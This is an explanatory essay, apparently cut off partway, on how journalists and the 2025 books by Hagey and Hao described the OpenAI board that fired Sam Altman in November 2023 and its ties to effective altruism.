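# How journalists have described the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman and its ties to effective altruism

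## The board in November 2023 and its members' ties to effective altruism

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had a deal to return. The four directors who voted him out were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. Journalists have disagreed ever since about how much those ties explain the firing.

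### What the board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Four years later it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that investors could buy into for a capped return, which was 100 times their stake in the first round. The charity's board kept control of both organizations. OpenAI (2019) told investors when it announced the arrangement that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

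The directors therefore had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity, and no duty to make a profit for anyone. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about nonprofit directors' duties in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer told the jury that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that mission.

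OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, which California's attorney general received with the organization's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), allowed a majority of directors to elect new directors and to remove sitting ones with or without cause. The board could dismiss any officer on the same terms, and there were no shareholders above it. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the week of the crisis, described the board as "answerable only to itself". That is nearly right, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over the charity, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, reminded them in an open letter.

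One detail of the bylaws matters for everything that follows. Any two directors could call a special meeting, but a quorum was a majority of the directors in office, and a decision needed a majority of those present. On a board of six, that means at least four people at the meeting and at least three votes. Toner and McCauley could have summoned a meeting by themselves. They could not have won a vote at one. (The 2016 text also capped the board at seven, and OpenAI listed eight directors by March 2019, so the directors had probably amended it by then, perhaps in other places too.)

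### The five days

- Friday 17 November: The board told Altman by video call that he was out. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company for the time being. The directors also took the chairmanship from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press.
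- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: The two sides negotiated over Altman's return and failed to agree. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft, a minority investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new research division of their own. Sutskever apologised in public and asked for both men's reinstatement. By mid-afternoon more than 95 per cent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, by the count in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.
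- Tuesday 21 November: Altman and the board reached a deal. Shear had threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and he now made way. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and had reportedly played a major role in the talks, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*.

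### Effective altruism, its money and FTX

The core idea of effective altruism is to compare the good that different donations would do and give where a dollar does the most. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, applies this idea to public charities. Its recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Karnofsky's biography at the Carnegie Endowment.

Effective altruists look for problems that other donors neglect, which led some of them to AI early. They feared that progress would compound until somebody built a system far more capable than people before anyone had prepared for it. Platformer counts effective altruist groups among the early funders of research on the long-term consequences of AI, years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Part of the movement now prioritizes preventing an AI catastrophe. People outside the movement also worry about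 AI. Altman signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The largest funder associated with the movement is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds work on AI as well as vaccine research, farm animal welfare and campaigns to loosen housing rules. By June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, according to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*.

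Being called an effective altruist did a person little harm in Silicon Valley until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's most famous adherents and had set out to get rich as fast as possible in order to give the money away. He defrauded FTX's customers of billions of dollars, and a jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before Altman's firing. Critics now had an example of where calculation about the greater good could lead, and "effective altruist" could be an accusation as well as a description.

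### How the board came down to six

The movement's formal connection with OpenAI dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. Under the published terms (Open Philanthropy, 2017), Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the organisation's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and basic research.

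Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all a role in shaping OpenAI's approach to safety. It considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, though it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, records the same sum and board seat.

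Open Philanthropy also disclosed some unusually close relationships. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (Christiano has since become a director himself: OpenAI's *Our structure* names him on the present board, next to D'Angelo.)

Musk, a co-founder, left the board on 20 February 2018, and OpenAI (2018) then listed four directors: Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman. Karnofsky, the head of an EA funder, briefly held one of the four votes before the board grew.

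The day after the firing, Loeber used tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles to piece together the board's membership in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Loeber could not find the date McCauley joined, but coverage of her deposition, which jurors watched in May 2026, gives it as November 2018. The table leaves out two early officers, Chris Clark and Jonathan Levy.

| Director | Joined | Left |
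|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | December 2015 | 17 November 2023 (since returned) |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 | 20 February 2018 |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 | autumn 2021 |
| Greg Brockman | by the end of 2017 | 17 November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | by the end of 2017 | November 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | January 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | 24 April 2018 | still a director |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 | November 2019 |
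| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 | November 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 | 23 March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | 3 May 2021 | 13 July 2023 |
| Helen Toner | 8 September 2021 | November 2023 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. OpenAI named Zilis as a director in March 2019, but its tax filings first list her for 2020. Hoffman's LinkedIn profile gives January 2023 as his departure date, while Platformer gives March, when the news came out. Karnofsky left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI's 2021 tax return, which ProPublica publishes, lists both Karnofsky and Toner, but it includes everyone who served during the year, so it doesn't show whether they were ever on the board at the same time.

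Three directors left the board in 2023, and nobody replaced them. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, cited possible conflicts with his investments. Zilis, an associate of Musk's, gave no public reason. Hurd, a former Republican congressman whom OpenAI (2021) had brought in for his knowledge of public policy, left to run for president. Their departures raised Toner and McCauley's share of the votes from two in nine to two in six. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed.

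### What ties the four directors had

Toner's ties are the easiest to document because OpenAI published the main one. OpenAI (2021) said in announcing her appointment that she had "advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy while at Open Philanthropy". In the same announcement, Altman said he was delighted, and Brockman praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI. Her colleagues therefore knew about this work and presented it as a qualification. EA Crux Project's *Helen Toner*, a reference page and a weaker source, also lists an earlier job at GiveWell and a link to effective altruism's Melbourne chapter.

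In 2023, Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch in 2019 with $55 million over five years. This was a looser tie to the funder than working there, because a university centre's donor does not employ its staff.

People often say that Toner inherited an "EA seat" from Karnofsky. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to succeed him, and called the seat "bought-and-paid-for". Karnofsky may plausibly have picked her, since he had run the organisation she used to work for and left the board within weeks of her arrival. But no document supports the claim that the seat was bought. Open Philanthropy's published terms put Karnofsky on the board but don't mention a successor, and the three years of funding had run out before Toner joined. Under the 2016 bylaws,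 a new director needed the votes of a majority of the existing directors, so Karnofsky could recommend Toner but not appoint her on his own.

McCauley's ties to effective altruism (EA) came through board seats. As a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, she shared legal responsibility for running the charity. This was the most direct institutional tie any of the four had, apart from Toner's old job. McCauley also sat with Toner on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British-founded research group. According to Loeber, that board had six members, including an Open Philanthropy employee, and most of GovAI's money had come from Open Philanthropy. Another member was Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the EA movement.

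The GovAI connection shows that Toner and McCauley knew each other outside OpenAI and that both knew prominent effective altruists. Loeber concluded from it that the two would predictably vote together, but an advisory seat is not enough to prove that.

Platformer wrote that Toner and McCauley both "have worked in the effective altruism movement". This is true of Toner, but true of McCauley only if a trusteeship counts as work. OpenAI called McCauley a technology entrepreneur, and neither its announcements nor Loeber's timeline lists a paid job for her at an EA organisation. A Financial Times profile, reposted by Today in the Markets, called both women supporters of effective altruism. That is the reporter's description, not their own, but it is fair given their records. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a passage collected in Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley*, describes McCauley's husband, the actor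 Joseph Gordon-Levitt, as "a long-time effective altruist", though his views are not evidence of hers.

D'Angelo's connection to effective altruism is less clear. He runs the question-and-answer site Quora and, according to the same blog, "has never explicitly identified with EA or the AI risk movement". He has, however, long known Moskovitz, the movement's biggest donor. He was Facebook's chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008, while Moskovitz was still there, and later sat on the board of Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran. These business ties are separate from Moskovitz's philanthropy and are not evidence of what D'Angelo believes. Loeber saw a different kind of conflict of interest in D'Angelo, whose chatbot platform, Poe, partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them.

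Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, has the fewest documented ties to effective altruism. In 2023 he was co-leading an OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, so he plainly took the danger seriously. But OpenAI's announcements and Loeber's timeline contain no record of him working for an EA organisation, sitting on the board of one or professing EA beliefs. Like Altman and Brockman, he served alongside Karnofsky for about four years and worked for a company that accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

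## News reports of 2023 and 2024

When the directors fired Altman, they accused him of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Within days, The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* pointed out that OpenAI "didn't say what Altman had actually done" and that gossip had filled the gap. Effective altruism was an obvious subject for gossip because two of the four directors had ties to it, a jury had just convicted its most famous donor, and the directors weren't talking. This led to the EA explanation, which is that the directors fired Altman because of effective-altruist beliefs or loyalties. Altman's advisers also helped to promote it, though that came out only later.

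### Two camps inside the company

On 19 November, two days after the firing, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic, for which they had interviewed ten current and former employees. They called the firing "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes", one group that wanted to turn the technology into products quickly and another that feared AI could threaten humanity's existence and wanted extreme caution. *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) quotes this passage.

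Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier had driven the two groups apart. The first took it as proof that the technology would sell, while the second saw 100 million people using it in ways that OpenAI had not expected, some of them abusive, and concluded that it had been right to worry. Altman and Brockman belonged to the first group, and Sutskever increasingly to the second. The New York Times similarly reported early on that Sutskever was growing alarmed about the technology's risks and thought Altman was paying too little attention to them.

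The Atlantic's account differs somewhat from the EA explanation. It described camps of employees divided by how much they feared AI, and plenty of people fear AI without belonging to the movement. The article's ten employee sources could describe the mood at the company, but few employees know what directors say to each other in private. When Hendrix asked Hao on 22 November whether anyone knew exactly why the board had fired Altman, she answered, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." She could not tell whether Sutskever was a central player or "just the messenger", or who was behind the leaks that other reporters were printing. The article is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a real split over safety, but much weaker evidence that the split caused the firing.

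### Blaming the movement outright

A commentary in Fortune (2023) on 20 November noted that OpenAI and FTX, the companies of "the two Sams", both had a link to effective altruism. It called OpenAI's case "more complicated" and said that nobody knew whether Sutskever was an effective altruist. Fortune (2023) quoted Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Khosla had money at stake and no seat on the board, so his remark is better evidence of how investors felt than of why the directors acted.

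The Wall Street Journal put the EA explanation in the headline of a news article by Robert McMillan and Deepa Seetharaman, *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—And Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*. The line beneath, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern preserves in a bibliography, began "Sam Altman's Firing Showed the Influence of Effective Altruism". This argument is attractive because it explains why the board would risk destroying a business worth up to $90 billion. Directors who feared a catastrophe might take a risk that directors of an ordinary company hardly would.

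Four board members voted to fire Altman, but only Toner and McCauley had clear ties to effective altruism, which weakens the argument that the movement caused the firing. Sutskever's fear of advanced AI could explain his vote, but he held that view without joining the movement.

The EA explanation also changed how journalists described the people involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (30 November 2023) said that Toner "is seen as a leading figure" in effective altruism, though her record in the movement was much more modest. The article also quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the whole drama "came from trying to slow down AI".

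People at OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of why the board fired Altman. According to Platformer, Sutskever told staff the day after the firing that the board had needed to act so that OpenAI's technology "benefits all of humanity", and some of them took this to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Hours later Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with safety, security or finances and came from "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Then Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Fortune (2023) printed the rest of his post, in which he said he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

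Shear's statement deserves more weight than Lightcap's, because the directors had just hired Shear and he had good reason to ask them why they had fired Altman, whereas Lightcap did not sit on the board. But Shear ruled out only a "specific disagreement". The directors could have had no objection to any particular product and still thought that Altman could not be trusted with dangerous technology.

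Reuters offered another theory, that the firing was triggered by a research advance called Q*, which could reportedly do basic arithmetic. Other sources soon told reporters that the advance was modest and doubted that it had led to the firing.

### Toner's paper and the quarrel over it

On 21 November the New York Times reported a more concrete dispute, citing several unnamed insiders and an email from Altman that its reporters had seen. According to Al-Sibai's summary in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, Altman had met Toner to complain about a paper she had co-written, which he thought criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. He considered this dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over a data leak. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper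 as academic work. Altman then sought to remove her from the board, which The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* also reported, citing the Times.

Toner published the paper, *Decoding Intentions*, in October 2023 as part of her job at Georgetown. It is about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Its answer is the costly signal, a statement or action that makes the sender lose money, votes or reputation if it breaks the promise. Two of the three case studies concern governments, and only the third, on large language models, compares OpenAI with Anthropic.

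In March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, a document that set out the model's risks. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers received it well but that it did little to persuade anyone else that OpenAI took safety seriously, because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had created a sense of urgency at other companies. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. Toner and her co-authors also listed complaints about OpenAI's use of copyrighted material, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and users' success in getting round its models' safety rules.

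The paper was more favorable to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, giving up an early start in the market. The paper presented this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

Altman had a point, because Toner had co-written a comparison that favoured a competitor while she was on OpenAI's board. But the comparison was milder than some reports suggested. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* described an accusation that OpenAI had deliberately fuelled the hype, whereas Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". According to the Wall Street Journal, Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better and had not expected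 readers outside academia.

The paper's publication was the most concrete incident in the EA explanation of the firing. A critic could point out that Toner had worked for Karnofsky's organisation and was now praising a company that his wife had helped to found. But the paper's argument comes from scholarship on how states signal to one another, and someone with no interest in effective altruism could have written it.

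The Times report fits better with the board-control explanation, which holds that the firing grew out of a fight over who would hold the board's seats. Gwern argued early on, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on 22 November, that removing Toner would have given Altman "a temporary majority with which to appoint a replacement director", and then more replacements. With Toner gone, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five votes, provided that Sutskever stayed on Altman's side. But three votes would not have been enough to remove her at a full meeting of six, so Altman needed at least one of the independent directors. Gwern was reasoning from the vote count and had no inside knowledge of what Altman intended.

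### "A bunch of effective altruists"

The Wall Street Journal's reporting complicates the EA explanation of the firing. It said that OpenAI's leaders and employees had grown worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", as one of them put it. Some of the worry was about Toner, because she had worked at Open Philanthropy. On 15 November, two days before the firing, they were discussing the problem on Slack, where one senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning its distance from the movement.

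The reporters' sources evidently included people who had seen the messages or were among those executives. If the report is right, effective altruism mattered in November 2023, weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, because executives saw it as a liability and wanted to be rid of it. That would give Altman's side a motive for wanting Toner gone, but it does not show whether Toner or McCauley acted on EA beliefs.

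The Journal reported that Sutskever was a member of that channel, but not that the messages changed his mind. He may have changed sides because he read the discussion and realised that the complaint about Toner's paper was a pretext, but that is an inference.

### Complaints about Altman's conduct

In December, journalists turned to how Altman treated people. Most of their reporting supports the explanation that the directors fired him because they no longer trusted what he told them.

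Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker that after the quarrel over the paper, Altman approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some felt that he had misrepresented them to each other as supporting her removal. A person familiar with the board's discussions told Duhigg that Altman would "play them off against each other by lying about what other people thought", and that such things had gone on for years. A source on Altman's side told Duhigg that Altman admitted to being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating anybody. According to The Decoder's summary, Altman considered this "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and thought some directors were inexperienced.

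Duhigg's account also helps explain why the board stayed silent, which had let the EA explanation spread. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told him the directors felt bound by confidentiality. The directors would not even mention the campaign against Toner when people asked for an example of Altman's lack of candour.

That month, Time magazine cited two people familiar with the discussions who said Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner out immediately. They said the episode was one of several that persuaded the four directors that they couldn't supervise a chief executive they didn't believe, but that it hadn't prompted the firing.

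On 8 December, the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman that autumn. They accused him of psychological abuse, of setting employees against each other and of creating "pockets of chaos and delays", according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*. Several employees told the board that they feared retaliation. The Post called the complaints a major factor in the board's decision. It said the firing came at least partly from a sense that Altman's behaviour made him impossible to oversee, though others had first presented it as a clash over safe AI.

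This case is more detailed than any previously made for the EA explanation, but less independent than it looks. The Post relied on "two people familiar with the board's thinking", and The New Yorker and Time described some of their sources in almost the same words. A handful of people close to the directors may have supplied much of all three accounts, and the directors had good reason to prefer a story about dishonesty to one about ideology. Still, the executives could confirm or deny the complaints attributed to them, so those complaints did not depend on the directors' word alone.

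The New York Times reported in March 2024 that one of those executives was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had written Altman a private memo questioning his management and had taken her concerns to the board. Fortune (2024) wrote that the board "in part seized upon" her criticism, and The Decoder (2024) reported that she had described manipulative behaviour. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) later quoted her reply, in which she called the story the previous board's attempt "to scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims". She evidently thought that the former directors were the source. Her share of the responsibility is therefore in dispute, but if she did raise concerns about Altman's management, the board had heard them from a senior executive who was running much of the company, and not just from Toner and McCauley.

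### What the participants said in 2024

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. According to OpenAI, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. The company published only a summary, on 8 March 2024, the day it announced Altman's return to the board. The summary attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, and stated that worries about "product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances had not prompted the decision. It also stated that the old board had acted within its discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

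This is the most direct denial about safety in the public record of the time, and it agrees with what Shear had said. It does not mention effective altruism. As 9to5Mac (2024) observed, the summary also gives no reason for the loss of trust. Without the full report, outsiders could not check whether the lawyers had found that Altman misled the directors.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. She also addressed the question of why, if Altman was so bad, nearly the whole staff had demanded his return. She said employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, and Quartz quoted her as saying that people had not appreciated "how scared people are to go against Sam". She pointed to earlier clashes at Altman's first company, Loopt, and at Y Combinator, the start-up programme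 he used to run. If those clashes were similar, they count against the EA explanation, because Loopt made a location-sharing app and had nothing to do with AI safety.

That same month Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves. Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse* summarised the former directors' case that two executives had reported psychological abuse and a "toxic atmosphere", and that governments needed to regulate companies like OpenAI to protect the public. They gave safety as the reason the board's oversight mattered, but the misconduct they described was Altman's treatment of the board and his staff. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding about product safety. Effective altruism may still have played a smaller part, since directors who feared a catastrophe might have been quicker than others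 to fire a chief executive for being evasive.

Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a fellow director, replied in The Economist. Taylor had already told reporters on a call in March that the new board saw the cause of the firing as "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", not worries about product safety (OODA Loop, 2024). He also said the old board had acted in good faith. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, called the reply in The Economist "deeply misleading, verging on defamatory" in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*.

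Marcus was also defending Toner against an anonymous post on X that disputed the significance of her story about Twitter. Her own paper contains the best context for that story. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's other customers were already using widely, so the company may not have thought the launch was a matter for its board.

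## The two books of 2025: Hagey's "The Optimist" and Hao's "Empire of AI"

For eighteen months after the firing, most of what the public knew about the directors' reasons came from short articles that relied on a few unnamed sources. On 20 May 2025, two reporters published books that covered the firing at length. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman. Karen Hao, who had described OpenAI's two camps in The Atlantic two days after the firing, wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical history of the company.

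Hagey drew on more than 250 interviews, according to Prometheusroot, a website that summarises books. She pursued the main people in the story, including Altman, for over a year, according to the blog post *OpenAI Saga Part 4*. She evidently spoke to him, because she told a podcast that he "is so much fun to talk to". Hao interviewed more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it, according to Big Think, and over 90 of them were current or former employees.

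Both totals are large, but only six people sat on the board. Most of Hao's interviews also served a different argument, that AI companies behave like colonial empires in how they take data, labour, energy and water. Her account of the firing hardly leaves Silicon Valley, although the law professor Tim Wu, in a New York Times review quoted in *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), praised the book as "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley".

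### Thiel's warning

Hagey's version reached readers first, through an excerpt in the Wall Street Journal in late March 2025. The excerpt opens at a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing, where Peter Thiel, an investor and early backer of OpenAI, warned Altman about effective altruists in his company. The book's prologue also opens with this dinner, according to the page *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey* on Pedro Doria's wiki.

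Thiel was particularly worried about Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher he had once funded, who had long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Thiel told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Altman brushed this off by pointing out that Musk, who had raised similar alarms, had left OpenAI in 2018.

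The scene is good evidence of what Altman was hearing from a friend that month, but poor evidence about the board, because Thiel was not on it and was talking mostly about employees. If half of them had held Yudkowsky's views, and those views made people want Altman gone, the directors should have had plenty of support inside the company. Instead, about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave. They also had money at stake, "millions of dollars each" by Hagey's account, so the letter is not a reliable measure of what they believed, but it is hard to reconcile with Thiel's description of the company.

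### What the directors held against Altman

After the dinner, Hagey gives a different set of causes, which began about a year before the firing.

One was a year-long fight over new directors, according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, which summarises an interview with Hagey. Altman often rejected other people's candidates and proposed his friends. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a rough summary of her reporting that misspells several names, adds that the directors were deadlocked over which AI safety expert to appoint, and that Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, including Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

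This deadlock may be why nobody replaced the three directors who left in 2023. It is also where effective altruism matters most directly in Hagey's account. If Cotra had joined the board of six, three of its seven members would have had clear ties to the movement, and Altman could reasonably have objected to that. But Toner and McCauley had an ordinary reason for wanting an expert. According to TBPN Digest, they were frustrated at lacking the technical knowledge to judge how risky OpenAI's models were.

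Hagey also reports two incidents involving the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that only one had been approved, according to TBPN Digest and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

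Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman and Brockman then didn't mention the test during a six-hour meeting with the other directors. One of the independent directors heard about it in a hallway conversation afterwards. By this account, the directors' complaint against Altman was that he hadn't told them about the test.

The directors had assumed that the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund the company had announced in 2021, belonged to OpenAI. In the summer of 2023 one of them overheard someone talking about it at a dinner party, and the board later learned that Altman owned it personally. Executives first called this a temporary arrangement for tax reasons, then said it had been the quickest way to set up the fund.

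Altman took no fees and no share of the profits, according to TBPN Digest, so the arrangement may not have enriched him. But he had told Congress that he had no financial stake in OpenAI, and the directors were supposed to check such things. They had learned of his ownership by accident and then heard two explanations for it.

Murati complained about how Altman managed people. Brockman officially reported to her, but whenever they disagreed he went directly to Altman. When she raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she said she didn't intend to take her feedback to the board. She eventually talked to the directors.

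Sutskever had a similar grievance. Altman had promised him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could each direct the company's research, and the confusion wasted months of work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI #12*, Sutskever then started looking for a way to replace Altman. He collected dozens of examples of what he considered lies and toxic behaviour, many backed by screenshots from Murati, and sent them to Toner in self-deleting emails.

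In one of these examples, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, could skip the deployment safety board. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. Mowshowitz thought skipping the review could be defended, but misreporting the lawyer's advice could not.

The last item concerns Toner's paper. Journalists had reported in December 2023 that Altman misrepresented one director's view of Toner to another. Hagey named the directors, writing that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of the paper, when McCauley had said no such thing. Sutskever later commented on Hagey's account under oath. Toner had already said on the record in 2024 that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, as Fortune reported. She was the target, so she is not a neutral witness, but readers could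 at least see who was making the accusation.

### Why the directors kept quiet

Hagey offers a better explanation of the board's silence than earlier reporters did. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and the directors were counting on her to run the company. They felt they could not describe the evidence without exposing her.

The plan failed almost at once. When the directors asked Murati to take over, they hadn't told even her why they were firing Altman. She and other executives soon threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Mowshowitz pointed out that a wish to protect Murati doesn't explain why the board kept its reasons from her.

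This also changes the picture of Murati's role. In 2024 she accused the old board of making her a scapegoat. The Decoder concluded from Hagey's reporting that Murati played a central part in Altman's removal and that her earlier denial was wrong. That goes a little too far, because she could have given the directors damaging material without asking them to fire anyone. If they really told her so little, she may not have known what they would do with it.

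### Does the excerpt refute its own opening?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, thought Hagey's reporting was excellent but her opening was misleading. He called Thiel's story "frankly false and paranoid" and worried that many people would stop reading before they reached the actual causes of the firing. He believed Altman was fired for ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, and that the firing had nothing to do with effective altruists or "the safety people". He argued that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what had happened.

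Other readers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Hagey's work. The Decoder wrote that it "adds weight" to reports that safety concerns were central to the firing. The host of Keen On America, a podcast that interviewed Hagey, attributed the firing in the show notes to tensions between a safety-focused "effective altruism" faction and the more commercial Altman, but also mentioned the board's belief that it had seen "a pattern of deliberate deception".

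Mowshowitz is mostly right about effective altruism. Nothing in Hagey's list requires a director to believe in it. Even a director with no interest in the movement would want to know that the chief executive owned the company's venture fund or had invented a colleague's opinion. Sutskever and Murati, who supplied most of the evidence, had no known tie to the movement.

He is less convincing when he says that the firing was not about safety. Three of the grievances concern the deployment safety board, and the quarrel over new directors was about whether to appoint a safety expert. These complaints are about honesty, but specifically honesty about safety, which this board existed to oversee. Mowshowitz and The Decoder disagree partly because "safety" can mean different things. Hagey acknowledged to TWiT that it was a slippery term at OpenAI, and recalled that Altman had once defined it as a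 world that is better off with AI than without it. Her list of grievances has little to do with fear of extinction but much to do with reviewing products before release.

Mowshowitz does see one role for effective altruism in the affair. He thinks stories like Thiel's made Altman and his allies fear an EA takeover, and that this fear led Altman to go after Toner. The executives' messages of 15 November, in which they worried about looking like effective altruists, fit that explanation well. He is more critical of Altman's tactics because, by his count, Altman had five allies on a board of nine, not counting Sutskever, and let three of them leave without getting replacements elected.

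### Hao's Doomers and Boomers

Hao gives effective altruism much more space than Hagey's list of grievances does. In a chapter called *Gods and Demons*, she presents it as an ideology that suited Silicon Valley because it let people feel moral while getting rich and thinking about the far future.

Hao starts with expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. In 2013 William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, used it to argue that a graduate could do about forty times more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity. He assumed that the rich graduate could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would otherwise have joined, which would do twenty times as much good. He also assumed that half of the good the graduate would have done as a charity worker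 would have happened anyway, which doubles the ratio to forty. Hao calls these numbers arbitrary.

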